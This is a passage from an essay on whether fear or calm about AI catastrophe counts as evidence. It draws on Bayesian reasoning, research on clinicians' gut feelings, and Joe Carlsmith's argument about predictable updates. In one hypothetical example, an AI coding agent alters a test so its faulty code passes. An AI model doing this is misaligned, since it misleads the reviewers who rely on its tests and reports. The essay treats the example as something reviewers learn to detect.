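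People who fear an unlikely catastrophe are not necessarily too afraid. Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment shows that the two payments for the shock are badly out of proportion, but it can't show whether $7 is too high or $10 is too low. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, even a 1% chance is an expected loss of about eight million lives, which surely justifies a good deal of worry. If the first friend's fear is about right for a 1% chance, the second friend, who is no more afraid at 50%, is not afraid enough.

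Acting on fear without comparing probabilities can put people in greater danger. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls hazards that could kill many people at once *dread risks*, and argues that people avoid them much more than hazards that kill as many people one at a time. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he compared road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks with the average for earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 more Americans had died on the road. That is about six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

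Fear may not have caused all of these deaths, because longer security queues also made flying less attractive. Some extra caution was also reasonable, since travellers in October 2001 did not know whether more hijackings would follow. But Sivak and Flannagan (2003), in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*, calculated that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month for flying to become as dangerous as driving.

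The attacks also show that too little fear can be dangerous. In August 2001 hardly anyone feared suicidal hijackers, though a determined attacker could force the cockpit doors on American airliners. Regulators required stronger doors only after nearly 3,000 people had died. A general rule of trusting fear less would have kept more people flying that autumn, but it would not have led to stronger doors before the attacks.

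### Too little fear of abstract and enormous harms

Fear may barely respond to how likely an outcome is, and it may also barely respond to how many people or animals would suffer. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked three groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

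*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) suggests that this happens when people value things by feeling rather than calculation. In one experiment, people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered considerably more for four than for one. With photographs, they offered about the same for either number, because one photograph was enough to produce the feeling and three more added little to it.

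A stronger claim is that people care less about many victims than about one. The evidence for this is mixed, and in some experiments people gave slightly more to the larger group. But the weaker claim, that feelings do not grow in proportion to the harm, is enough to matter here. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about AI events that cause at least 50 deaths and about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The second is roughly 16 million times as deadly as the first, but nobody can be 16 million times as frightened of it, so feeling about equally worried by both does not show that they are about equally serious.

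People may also feel little about human extinction because it is hard to think about at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes three psychological barriers which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues believe make people unresponsive to warnings that AI could kill everyone. They write as campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, and they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to build that demand.

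One barrier is that people avoid reminders of their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people anxious and that they respond by defending their worldview. If so, someone who hears that AI could kill them may dismiss the warning because it is frightening, and then feel calm. This is plausible, and many people do put off writing a will. But *Many Labs 4* (2022), a multi-laboratory project, failed to replicate one of the theory's central findings, that thinking about death makes people defend their own culture more strongly. The project did not test whether people avoid messages about death, so that part of the argument may still be right.

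Another barrier is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. It will be 8 times as great after one year, 64 times after two and 4,096 times after four. Someone who saw it rise from 1 to 8 in the first year and expected it to keep rising by 7 a year would predict 15 after two years and 29 after four. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even highly educated people make this mistake, and that knowing about the bias does not eliminate it. They think the bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.

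Exponential growth bias differs from the other barriers because it distorts the forecast as well as the feeling about it. A person who expects 29 will be calmer than one who expects 4,096, and that calm is a reasonable response to a bad forecast. But the low forecast is wrong only if the doubling continues. Many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off, and a person who expects AI to do so may have good reasons unrelated to the bias.

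The remaining barrier is that people engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nothing in human history resembles an AI takeover. Films have depicted one, but this may make matters worse, because a danger that reminds people of killer robots is easy to dismiss as fiction. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward case for their view, because it alarmed Americans about nuclear war although nobody had lived through a full-scale one. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people had seen cities destroyed in the Second World War. If this is right, people may start to fear an AI catastrophe only after a smaller disaster has shown them what one might look like.

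Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People also rarely searched online for "AI extinction", even when scientists' warnings were in the news. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI.

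This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't move many people to act, but it doesn't show why. Trippenbach and colleagues note that both experts and the public tend to consider AI catastrophe unlikely. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely has an ordinary reason to ignore messages about it. The test didn't separate people who had weighed the danger and dismissed it from people who had never managed to take it seriously. It also measured what would mobilise people, which is different from what worries them. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but when asked to rank society's problems, people placed AI below war, climate change and unemployment. They may be sincerely concerned without feeling the concern strongly.

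### Why these faults don't justify a general discount on fear

The faults in fear don't mostly push estimates of catastrophe upwards, so they don't justify automatically reducing a frightened person's estimate. Moods can raise or lower an estimate. Probability neglect makes the strength of fear a poor guide to probability without making people's estimates too high or too low. Exponential growth bias lowers estimates of how capable AI will become, and extinction may be too abstract to frighten people, however likely it is. No one has measured how much each of these affects estimates of AI catastrophe, so no one can say whether the errors make those estimates too high or too low overall, or how large any discount should be.

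The balance probably differs from person to person. Someone who reads about AI catastrophe every night and sleeps badly is more likely than most to have a self-reinforcing fear. Someone who has heard two radio interviews about extinction and was reminded of a film is more likely to feel too little. Lowering the first person's estimate of the risk may happen to bring it closer to the truth, but applying the rule only to frightened people leaves the second person's calm unexamined.

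Ruth's calm was probably a poor guide while the danger was still abstract to her, and the strength of her fear was probably a poor guide once the danger became vivid. Joe Carlsmith's late alarm followed a similar course. If we discounted only fear, we would discount what Ruth and Carlsmith felt once they were alarmed but not their earlier calm, which was at least as doubtful.

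## When a feeling is evidence about a hazard

If neither fear nor calm should be discounted automatically, people need a way to judge each feeling. Under Bayes' rule, a feeling is evidence of danger only if it is more probable when the danger is real than when it is not. The strength of the feeling matters only if strong feelings are a better guide to danger than weak ones.

### The test in numbers

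Suppose Ruth takes "high danger" to mean that AI is on course for a catastrophe and "low danger" to mean that it isn't, and she starts with a 10% credence in high danger. She judges that she would feel dread with probability 0.6 if the danger is high and 0.4 if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Feeling dread then moves her odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%.

In 1,000 situations like Ruth's, the danger would be high in 100, and she would feel dread in 60 of those. In the other 900 the danger would be low, and she would feel dread in 360. That makes 420 cases of dread, and the danger is high in only 60 of them, or one in seven. Ruth is less likely to feel dread when the danger is low, but low-danger cases are so common that they still account for most of her dread.

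Ruth feels no dread in the remaining 580 cases, and the danger is high in 40 of them. So if she checks and finds no dread, her credence that the danger is high should fall to about 7%, just as the smoke alarm's silence lowered the odds of a fire. She has a 42% chance of ending at about 14% and a 58% chance of ending at about 7%, which averages to the 10% she started with. If she expects checking her feelings to raise her credence on average, she has made a mistake.

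If she is equally likely to feel dread whether or not the hazard is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%. This is true whether the probability of dread is 0.6 or 0.95.

The 0.6 and the 0.4 are guesses, but Ruth can check them by working backwards from how much her fright changes her estimate. If it moves her from 10% to 50%, she is treating it as evidence with a ratio of 9. To justify that, she would need to believe something like that she would feel dread nine times in ten if AI were dangerous and only one time in ten if it were safe. But bad nights alone might frighten her more often than one time in ten.

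### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratio also depends on what Ruth has already taken into account. When the smoke alarm in the flat sounded, the probability of a fire rose from one in 1,000 to about 8.7%. If a neighbour then phones to say that he can hear the alarm, his call adds no evidence of a fire because he is reporting the same alarm, even though he hardly ever phones on a quiet evening. Multiplying the odds by 95 again would count the alarm twice and raise the probability to about 90%, even though burnt toast could have set off the alarm. A call to say that he smells smoke on the stairs would be new evidence.

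Ruth's fear could be like either call. Suppose she gave a catastrophe a 5% chance before she read the argument about AI escaping human control, and the argument persuaded her to raise that to 10%. If the same argument also frightens her, she has to compare how likely she is to feel dread after reading it if the danger is high with how likely she is to feel it if the danger is low. The argument is equally frightening in both cases, so the ratio is close to 1. It may be slightly higher, because she may also be reacting to something small she noticed but left out of her estimate. A ratio of 1.05 would take her from 10% to about 10.4%. If she uses 1.5 instead and moves to 14%, she has counted most of the argument's force twice.

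Two signals that agree are reassuring even when they have the same source, so it is easy to give them too much weight. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, point out that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality, so they become overconfident when their evidence is weak and repetitive.

Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children with coughs at general practices in England. Doctors and nurses examined each child and noted whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Of the children who gave them that feeling, 1.8% were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, so the odds of admission were 2.47 times as high.

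But the clinicians had also recorded ordinary signs of illness, such as wheezing. When Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for these signs and for facts such as the child's age, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A doctor who became more worried because of the wheeze, and then more worried again because of a gut feeling, would probably have counted the wheeze twice.

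Treatment might have made the clinicians' bad feelings look less predictive of hospital admission than they were. The clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a bad feeling about and 26% of the rest, and antibiotics could have kept some of the first group out of hospital. Turnbull and colleagues think this is unlikely, because other studies found that antibiotics made no difference to admissions.

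A feeling can also add a lot to an analysis. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues looked at 3,369 children in Flanders whom doctors had examined and judged not seriously ill. Six later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of those six (33%) and with 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%), a likelihood ratio of 25.5. A child's risk was about 4% when the doctor had the feeling and about 0.1% when the doctor did not, compared with about 0.2% overall.

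This ratio excludes most double counting, because the doctors had finished their assessment and found it reassuring. Their feeling seems to have come partly from the parents. Doctors were far more likely to have it when parents said the illness was unlike any their child had had before, information that a physical examination would not reveal.

The figure is very uncertain because it depends on two children, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82. Turnbull and colleagues also found no clear link with hospital admission when they used a similarly narrow definition of gut feeling. Still, the two studies differ in the way we should expect if a feeling is useful only when it draws on something the analysis left out.

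Calm can also be evidence. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, asked doctors in a Latvian emergency department whether they felt alarmed and, separately, whether they felt reassured about 162 feverish children. Of these children, 46 turned out to have a serious bacterial infection. Alarm had a likelihood ratio of 3.1 in favour of a serious infection, but the doctors had already noted standard warning signs in 21 of the 23 cases where their alarm was correct. Reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 8.8 in favour of no serious infection. Doctors felt reassured about 46 children, only two of whom had a serious infection.

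The absence of alarm was much less informative. Of the 120 children who caused no alarm, 23 (19%) had a serious infection, compared with 28% of all the children. Sensing that all is well is a response to something about the child, but a doctor may feel nothing because they missed the signs. Ruth felt nothing about AI in her first year, so her calm was the less informative kind.

### Practice and feedback

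Who has the feeling also seems to matter. In the Latvian study, alarm had a ratio of 4.9 when qualified paediatricians felt it and 2.4 when trainees did. Parents' belief that this illness was different or more severe had a ratio of 1.4, about the same as Ruth's dread in the example. The doctors' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference between qualified paediatricians and trainees could be due to chance. But the qualified paediatricians' range is entirely above the parents', and experience is a natural explanation for that gap.

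Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had each spent much of their careers studying intuition, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein its successes among people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when experience should help, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted that an intuition is the recognition of a pattern stored in memory, and that a person can acquire the right patterns only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise depends on such conditions.

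Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they found that the nurses were using signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had watched many babies and had found out soon afterward which ones were ill.

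Stock-pickers do not meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. That finding counts against careful analysis as well as gut feeling, since the experts were free to use both.

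Some environments are worse than unpredictable because people learn the wrong lessons from them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

A person can't detect these problems by introspection. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

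Kahneman and Klein were writing about hunches, but their conditions seem to apply to emotions like dread too, because dread can track a danger only if something has shaped it to respond to that danger. Personal experience can do this, and so can evolution, which may explain why people fear heights even if they have never fallen. But evolution can't have shaped anyone's fear to respond to AI in particular.

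### Do people who trust their feelings make better forecasts?

*Feeling the Future* (Pham, Lee and Stephen, 2012) reports eight studies that seem to support trusting feelings. In most of them, participants described either two or ten occasions on which trusting their feelings had worked out well. Thinking of two is easy, so people conclude that their feelings are trustworthy, whereas the difficulty of thinking of ten leads them to conclude the opposite. Participants then made a prediction. Two of the studies replaced the recall task with a question about how much participants generally trusted their feelings.

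People who trusted their feelings more did better every time. In a stock market study not shown in the table, their predictions of the Dow Jones index a week ahead were off by 480 points on average, compared with 655 for the others.

| What people predicted | People in the study | Correct, high trust | Correct, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% | 63.9% |
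| Order of three films at the box office | 171 | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 104 | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| College football champion (better-informed half only) | 306 | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Local weather in two days, first study | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Local weather in two days, second study | 116 | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather in two days, third study | 175 | 53.9% | 21.4% |

Trusting feelings helped only people who knew something about the subject. People who knew little about college football gained nothing. In the third weather study, trust in feelings also made no significant difference when participants predicted the weather at home in two weeks, or in Beijing and Melbourne in two days. Pham and colleagues suggest that feelings summarise a great deal that people have learned without noticing. If so, trusting them should help only when a person has learned something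 relevant and the future resembles the past closely enough for it to be useful. These conditions are much the same as Kahneman and Klein's.

The eight successful studies are weaker evidence than they appear. In the election, film, talent-show and football studies, everyone predicted the same event. If recalling two successes instead of ten had made people keener on Barack Obama, they would have looked like better forecasters because Obama won. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for the election study. The weather studies largely avoid it because the participants lived in many places. Some of the differences are also statistically weak. For the election study and the smallest weather study, a plain comparison of the percentages gives p-values of nearly 0.2, a weaker result than the paper reports for either.

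Independent replications of *Feeling the Future* would help, but there may not be any. FORRT's replication atlas lists 38 studies from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published the paper, that other researchers have tried to repeat, and *Feeling the Future* isn't one of them. The atlas marks 24 of the 38 as failures. Researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt, so this doesn't mean that most of the journal's findings are false, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on surprising results that nobody has repeated.

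None of the eight studies involved fear, either. Participants were asking themselves which outcome felt right, which is a long way from lying awake.

### Somatic markers and their critics

Pham and colleagues also draw on Antonio Damasio's card-game experiments, in which patients with frontal brain damage kept choosing the losing decks. Damasio explains this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. As Finucane and colleagues summarise it, experience attaches good or bad feelings, linked to bodily states, to people's mental images of outcomes. When a person imagines an outcome with a bad feeling attached, that feeling acts as an alarm. Damasio's group reported that healthy players showed this bodily warning, and began avoiding the losing decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. If so, the feeling gave players evidence they had not yet reached by conscious reasoning.

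Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004). They asked players more detailed questions during the game and found that those who were choosing well could nearly always already say which decks were better. If the players knew this much, their bodily reaction may have added nothing to their knowledge. Damasio's group replied that their hypothesis never required players to be ignorant, since feelings could still help people act on what they know. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but a feeling that only helps people act on what they already know is not extra evidence.

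Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered another explanation for the patients' losses. In the usual game, the bad decks pay out well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have lost because they had trouble changing their minds, not because they lacked a warning.

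### Fear as a perception of danger

Some philosophers think that requiring a record of success before a feeling counts for much, as the discussion has so far, puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Sabine Döring, in *Explaining Action by Emotion* (2003), and Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argue that emotions resemble perceptions. A red wall looks red to a person without any inference, and a growling dog strikes a frightened person as dangerous in the same way. Seeing the wall justifies the belief that it is red, unless there is a reason for doubt, such as a red lamp shining on it. Philosophers call such justification *defeasible*. On this view, fear of the dog justifies the belief that it is dangerous, unless the person knows, for example, that every dog has frightened them since one bit them in childhood.

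A well-known objection to the view that fear is just a perception is that fear can persist against a person's own judgement. A nervous flyer may sincerely judge that the plane is safe and remain terrified. Bennett Helm, in *Emotional Reason* (2001), argues that the flyer seems somewhat irrational. But nobody calls us irrational when a straight stick in water still looks bent after we know it is straight. If fear were just a perception, the two cases should not differ in this way.

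Döring replies that the flyer's fear and judgement conflict without contradicting each other. The flyer believes the plane is safe, but it still seems dangerous, just as a straight stick seems bent in water. Tappolet explains that we still criticise the flyer because people can retrain their emotions over time, but can't retrain their eyes to see the stick as straight.

These replies save the comparison with perception, but they make it less useful to anyone who wants to rely on fear. If fear can persist like an illusion, its persistence is no sign that it is accurate. And if people can train their fear well or badly, its reliability depends on the practice and feedback they have had.

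Fear also differs from sight in a way that raises the problem of double counting. We can ask a frightened person for their reasons, but it would be odd to ask for someone's reasons for seeing red. Michael Brady, who thinks that emotions are valuable mainly because they direct our attention, argues that those reasons are what justify the belief that something is dangerous. If a dog is dangerous because it is growling and off its lead, a person who has counted the growl and the missing lead shouldn't add their fear as a third piece of evidence.

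The perceptual theory is most plausible for the first moments of an encounter, when a person has a feeling but hasn't yet identified any reasons for it. Even then, a feeling that is equally likely whether or not the hazard is real isn't evidence of the hazard. Seeing a red wall is evidence that the wall is red only because we see red more often when it is. Fear also presents something as dangerous without giving a probability, so Ruth couldn't use it to choose between 10% and 20%.

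### Unease about a system and dread of extinction

Some feelings about AI could meet the conditions for skilled intuition. Imagine an engineer who has spent two years reviewing code written by AI agents. A change passes every test, but something about it bothers her. She looks more closely and finds that the agent has altered a test so that its faulty code would pass. She gets this kind of feedback every week, and the agents' tricks follow patterns she can learn.

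She could measure how well her unease predicts hidden faults. Suppose she records whether she feels uneasy about each of 500 changes, then has all of them checked thoroughly. Twenty contain a hidden fault. She was uneasy about 12 of those 20 (60%) and about 24 of the 480 sound changes (5%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 12.

She has to include the changes that did not bother her. If she investigates only when she is uneasy, she will never learn about the faults she missed, and her successes will make her overconfident. Her skill may also go out of date quickly, because a new model can fail in ways the old one did not.

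Even a well-trained feeling about one system is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about that system. Suppose the engineer thinks that an agent like this one would cheat with probability 0.6 if AI is on course for catastrophe and 0.4 if it isn't, since cheating would be common in both cases. Suppose also that she feels uneasy 60% of the time when an agent cheats and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The probability that she feels uneasy is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.38, if AI is on course for catastrophe, and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.27, if it isn't. Her unease is 12 times as likely if the agent cheats as if it doesn't, but only 1.4 times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't, which would raise a credence of 10% in catastrophe to about 13.5%. Even if her unease were infallible, the second ratio would be only 1.5, the same as for the cheating itself.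 Once she has confirmed the cheating and taken it into account, her unease is no further evidence about catastrophe.

Dread of human extinction has had no such training, because nobody has felt it many times and found out each time whether it was right. AI experts may have excellent instincts about why a model is misbehaving, but they learned them from problems that showed up within days, and the danger of extinction also depends on what companies and governments do over years. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others and find it hard to tell where their skill ends.

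The dread may still be warranted, but once we have counted the facts and arguments that provoked it, we have no good reason to give it a likelihood ratio far from 1. The same is true of an expert's settled feeling that everything will be fine. That feeling may resemble the Latvian doctors' reassurance, but the doctors had seen many feverish children and learned which ones were seriously ill.

Experience may even push people's feelings about extinction in the wrong direction. Anyone alive to look back on past fears of human extinction will find that none came true, whether such fears are usually foolish or often justified. Decades of failed predictions of doom can make someone calmer, but that feedback could never have included a case in which the fear was right.

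## What it means when worry rises as AI improves

A change in how much someone dreads extinction can reveal a mistake in their earlier estimate of the risk, though the dread itself may be poor evidence about extinction. Many people become more worried whenever a much better AI model appears, even if they had predicted one about that good. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, noticed this pattern in himself in 2023, the year the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also became publicly alarmed. In his essay, Carlsmith works out what a person who expects to become more worried should believe beforehand.

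### From trusting calm to doubting it

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but the danger didn't feel real to him. He could picture the flames and charred cities of a nuclear war, but when he thought about AI, he tried to picture microscopic robots and mostly failed. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he asked someone how to imagine AI killing them, and the person said "whirling knives."

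He met many others who accepted the danger in their reasoned beliefs (the "head") but viscerally expected ordinary life to carry on (the "gut"). At the time he thought this was an important sign that the arguments might be weaker than they looked, because people sometimes sense things their reasoning has missed. He still thinks that anyone who claims a belief but doesn't feel or act accordingly should ask why. But he now gives less weight to his own lack of worry about AI, partly because of how people feel about war and death.

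A young man who enlists at the start of a war may say, if asked, that the trenches will be awful and that he will probably watch friends die, but he doesn't feel it while he is surrounded by flags and smiling relatives. When it happens, he is shocked by something he predicted. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet. Similarly, everyone knows they will die, but some people only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans. Until then they may feel as if they will live forever, but that feeling isn't evidence that they will.

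In both cases the calm has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Carlsmith's early calm about AI was probably similar. But war and death are dangers that turned out to be real, and many people have read a persuasive prediction of disaster, gone on expecting a normal life, and had one. The examples therefore remove calm as a reason to doubt the arguments about AI, but they give no reason to accept those arguments.

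### Surprise at something already predicted

Carlsmith had other reasons to doubt his instincts. He had followed the research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and expected them to improve quickly. Yet part of him was surprised and alarmed when he first used one of the models of early 2023. He had also failed to imagine that people would simply talk to intelligent machines, although he had already talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

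In another case, a friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said he was very likely to see such an experiment someday.

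He calls recognising this kind of mistake "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin. Ordinary surprise shows people that their reasoning made a bad prediction. Here the prediction was good, and the surprise shows that they had information that their instincts did not reflect. Seeing a predicted event can still justify some change of belief, because the person wasn't certain it would happen, but much less than a real surprise would.

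Carlsmith has to judge in retrospect what he would have predicted, and people tend to exaggerate how foreseeable an event was once it has happened, an error psychologists call *hindsight bias*. He may have been less confident than he remembers, in which case his alarm was partly a reasonable response to news. Early 2023 also brought news besides the models themselves, such as the head of Microsoft announcing a race with Google. Carlsmith allows that some of his extra worry may have been justified but suspects it was mostly a mistake, and only a forecast written beforehand could settle the question.

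### What consistency requires

The mistake can be put in numbers. When Ruth considered checking herself for dread, her two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each was, averaged to the 10% she started with. The same should hold for anyone waiting for a piece of evidence:

credence now = (chance of the evidence × credence if it appears) + (chance of no evidence × credence if it doesn't appear)

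Carlsmith shows that it can be rational to predict which way your credence will move, though people often assume otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, has a 99% chance of becoming more confident. But good news would raise their confidence by only one percentage point, while bad news, which has a 1% chance, would lower it by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

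His main example looked ahead from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe caused by AI, at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their credence in doom should already be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

They should expect it to rise, since it has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points, though it also has a 20% chance of falling by 32.

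Now suppose that in 2023 this person can't really picture such a model. They guess that they would put doom at 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart and at 10% if it weren't, which gives

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

When the model arrives, it frightens them and they raise their estimate to 50% after all. If that reaction is sound, their 2023 estimate should have been 42%, so it was 24 points too low.

A bettor could exploit this inconsistency. In 2023 the person agrees that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so they expect to make $10. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30. They would then be willing to buy it back for $45, losing $15 whether or not doom occurred. If GPT-6 is unimpressive, no money changes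 hands, so these trades can only lose them money.

Nobody could collect on such a ticket. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay also objected that people can always turn down suspicious bets, but they can't avoid every decision that depends on the estimate. Someone who chooses a career or votes based on an 18% risk may wish they had chosen differently once their estimate reaches 50%, and they could have predicted this.

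Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would by then have built advanced AI systems able to plan and act. If a catastrophe requires such systems, his estimate implied a risk of about 8% (5% ÷ 65%) once they exist. He was in effect predicting that he would look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the risk at 20%, for example, he should have given 13% (20% × 65%) in 2021. He more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it.

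### How far worry can rise

The same averaging limits how much more worried anyone should expect to become. If the present credence is *c*, and *q* is the chance that it will later be at least *x* times as large, then the average future credence is at least *q* × *xc*, even if the credence falls to zero in every other case. This average has to equal *c*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*.

Someone whose credence is 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of it reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it reaching 10%. These limits apply to ever reaching those levels, because we can take the later moment to be the first day the credence gets there.

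The rule is most demanding for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad. A rise to 1% would be a 50,000-fold increase, so someone who holds that figure should see at most a one-in-50,000 chance of ever becoming that worried. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous and doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense, so the rule may trouble him less than someone who defends a tiny number. The rule applies equally to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

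A closely related rule can be used to check a particular fright. If someone gave an event a probability *p* beforehand, the event alone can't justify raising their credence from *c* to more than *c*/*p*. Suppose Ruth, who started at 10%, had been 80% sure that a model as good as her new one would appear within the year. Seeing it should raise her credence to no more than 10% ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. If she is at 30% after her frightening week, then something else about the model surprised her, her 10% was too low, or she is overreacting, and she can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

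People can also take these rules too seriously. Carlsmith imagines someone pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, reconsider, and say one in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, a rise that large should almost never happen, but this person made it without any strong new evidence about potatoes, because they never had a precise belief to begin with. For the same reason, he advises people who find that an old estimate was far too low to admit the error and move to the better number. If Thorstad's figure now looks wrong and 20% looks right, the improbability of such a change under the old figure is no reason to stop at 1%.

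### When worry should rise

A person who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe might expect to become calmer as the years pass without one. Carlsmith thinks this is usually right, since evidence should tend to move people towards the truth. So steadily growing worry is a warning that something is wrong with the original estimate. But there are exceptions, and he uses an example of Grace's to illustrate one.

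Suppose you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. After a mile you will probably see no sign, and your estimate should then rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, it should fall to zero. So you can be fairly confident both that you will become more worried and that you will survive.

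This works only because you can't tell a big waterfall from a small one in advance. If you could hear a big one from a mile away, silence would reassure you as you approached. Some views about AI have the same structure. A person may think that very advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe, but that there will be little evidence about its safety until late. This person should become more worried as AI improves, then calmer if it proves safe. Carlsmith accepts such views as reasonable, but he expects some clues to arrive early. He also objects to worriers who accept early evidence for their view and dismiss early evidence against it.

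Seeing no sign justifies only a small rise in the passenger's estimate, from 8% to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% has either noticed something unexpected about the river or didn't really believe their earlier estimate.

Moods that swing back and forth are harder to justify. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things will go well and on others he finds the argument for doom oddly specific. Suppose someone expects their credence in doom to rise from 20% to 30% and then fall back. The rise can be at most two-thirds likely. The fall raises their credence in survival from 70% to 80%, so it can be at most seven-eighths likely. A full swing therefore has a probability of at most about 58%, and ten in a row have a probability below 0.5%. Someone who expects to swing like this every week expects to be moved by something other than evidence. Grace suggests that people can hold only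 some of the considerations in mind at once, and that which ones they have in mind changes from day to day.

A single reversal is much less suspicious. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. New evidence could easily explain both moves. The post's writer adds that if people sense how forecasts may soon change, they have a reason to change their own now. That is correct if the writer has averaged over all the possible changes, including those in the other direction.

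### Whether to trust a future self

The averaging rule applies only to later beliefs that a person expects to form by responding sensibly to evidence. In Carlsmith's counterexample, a woman with a flying phobia knows that she will think a crash quite likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today, because being on board will frighten her without giving her any evidence about the plane.

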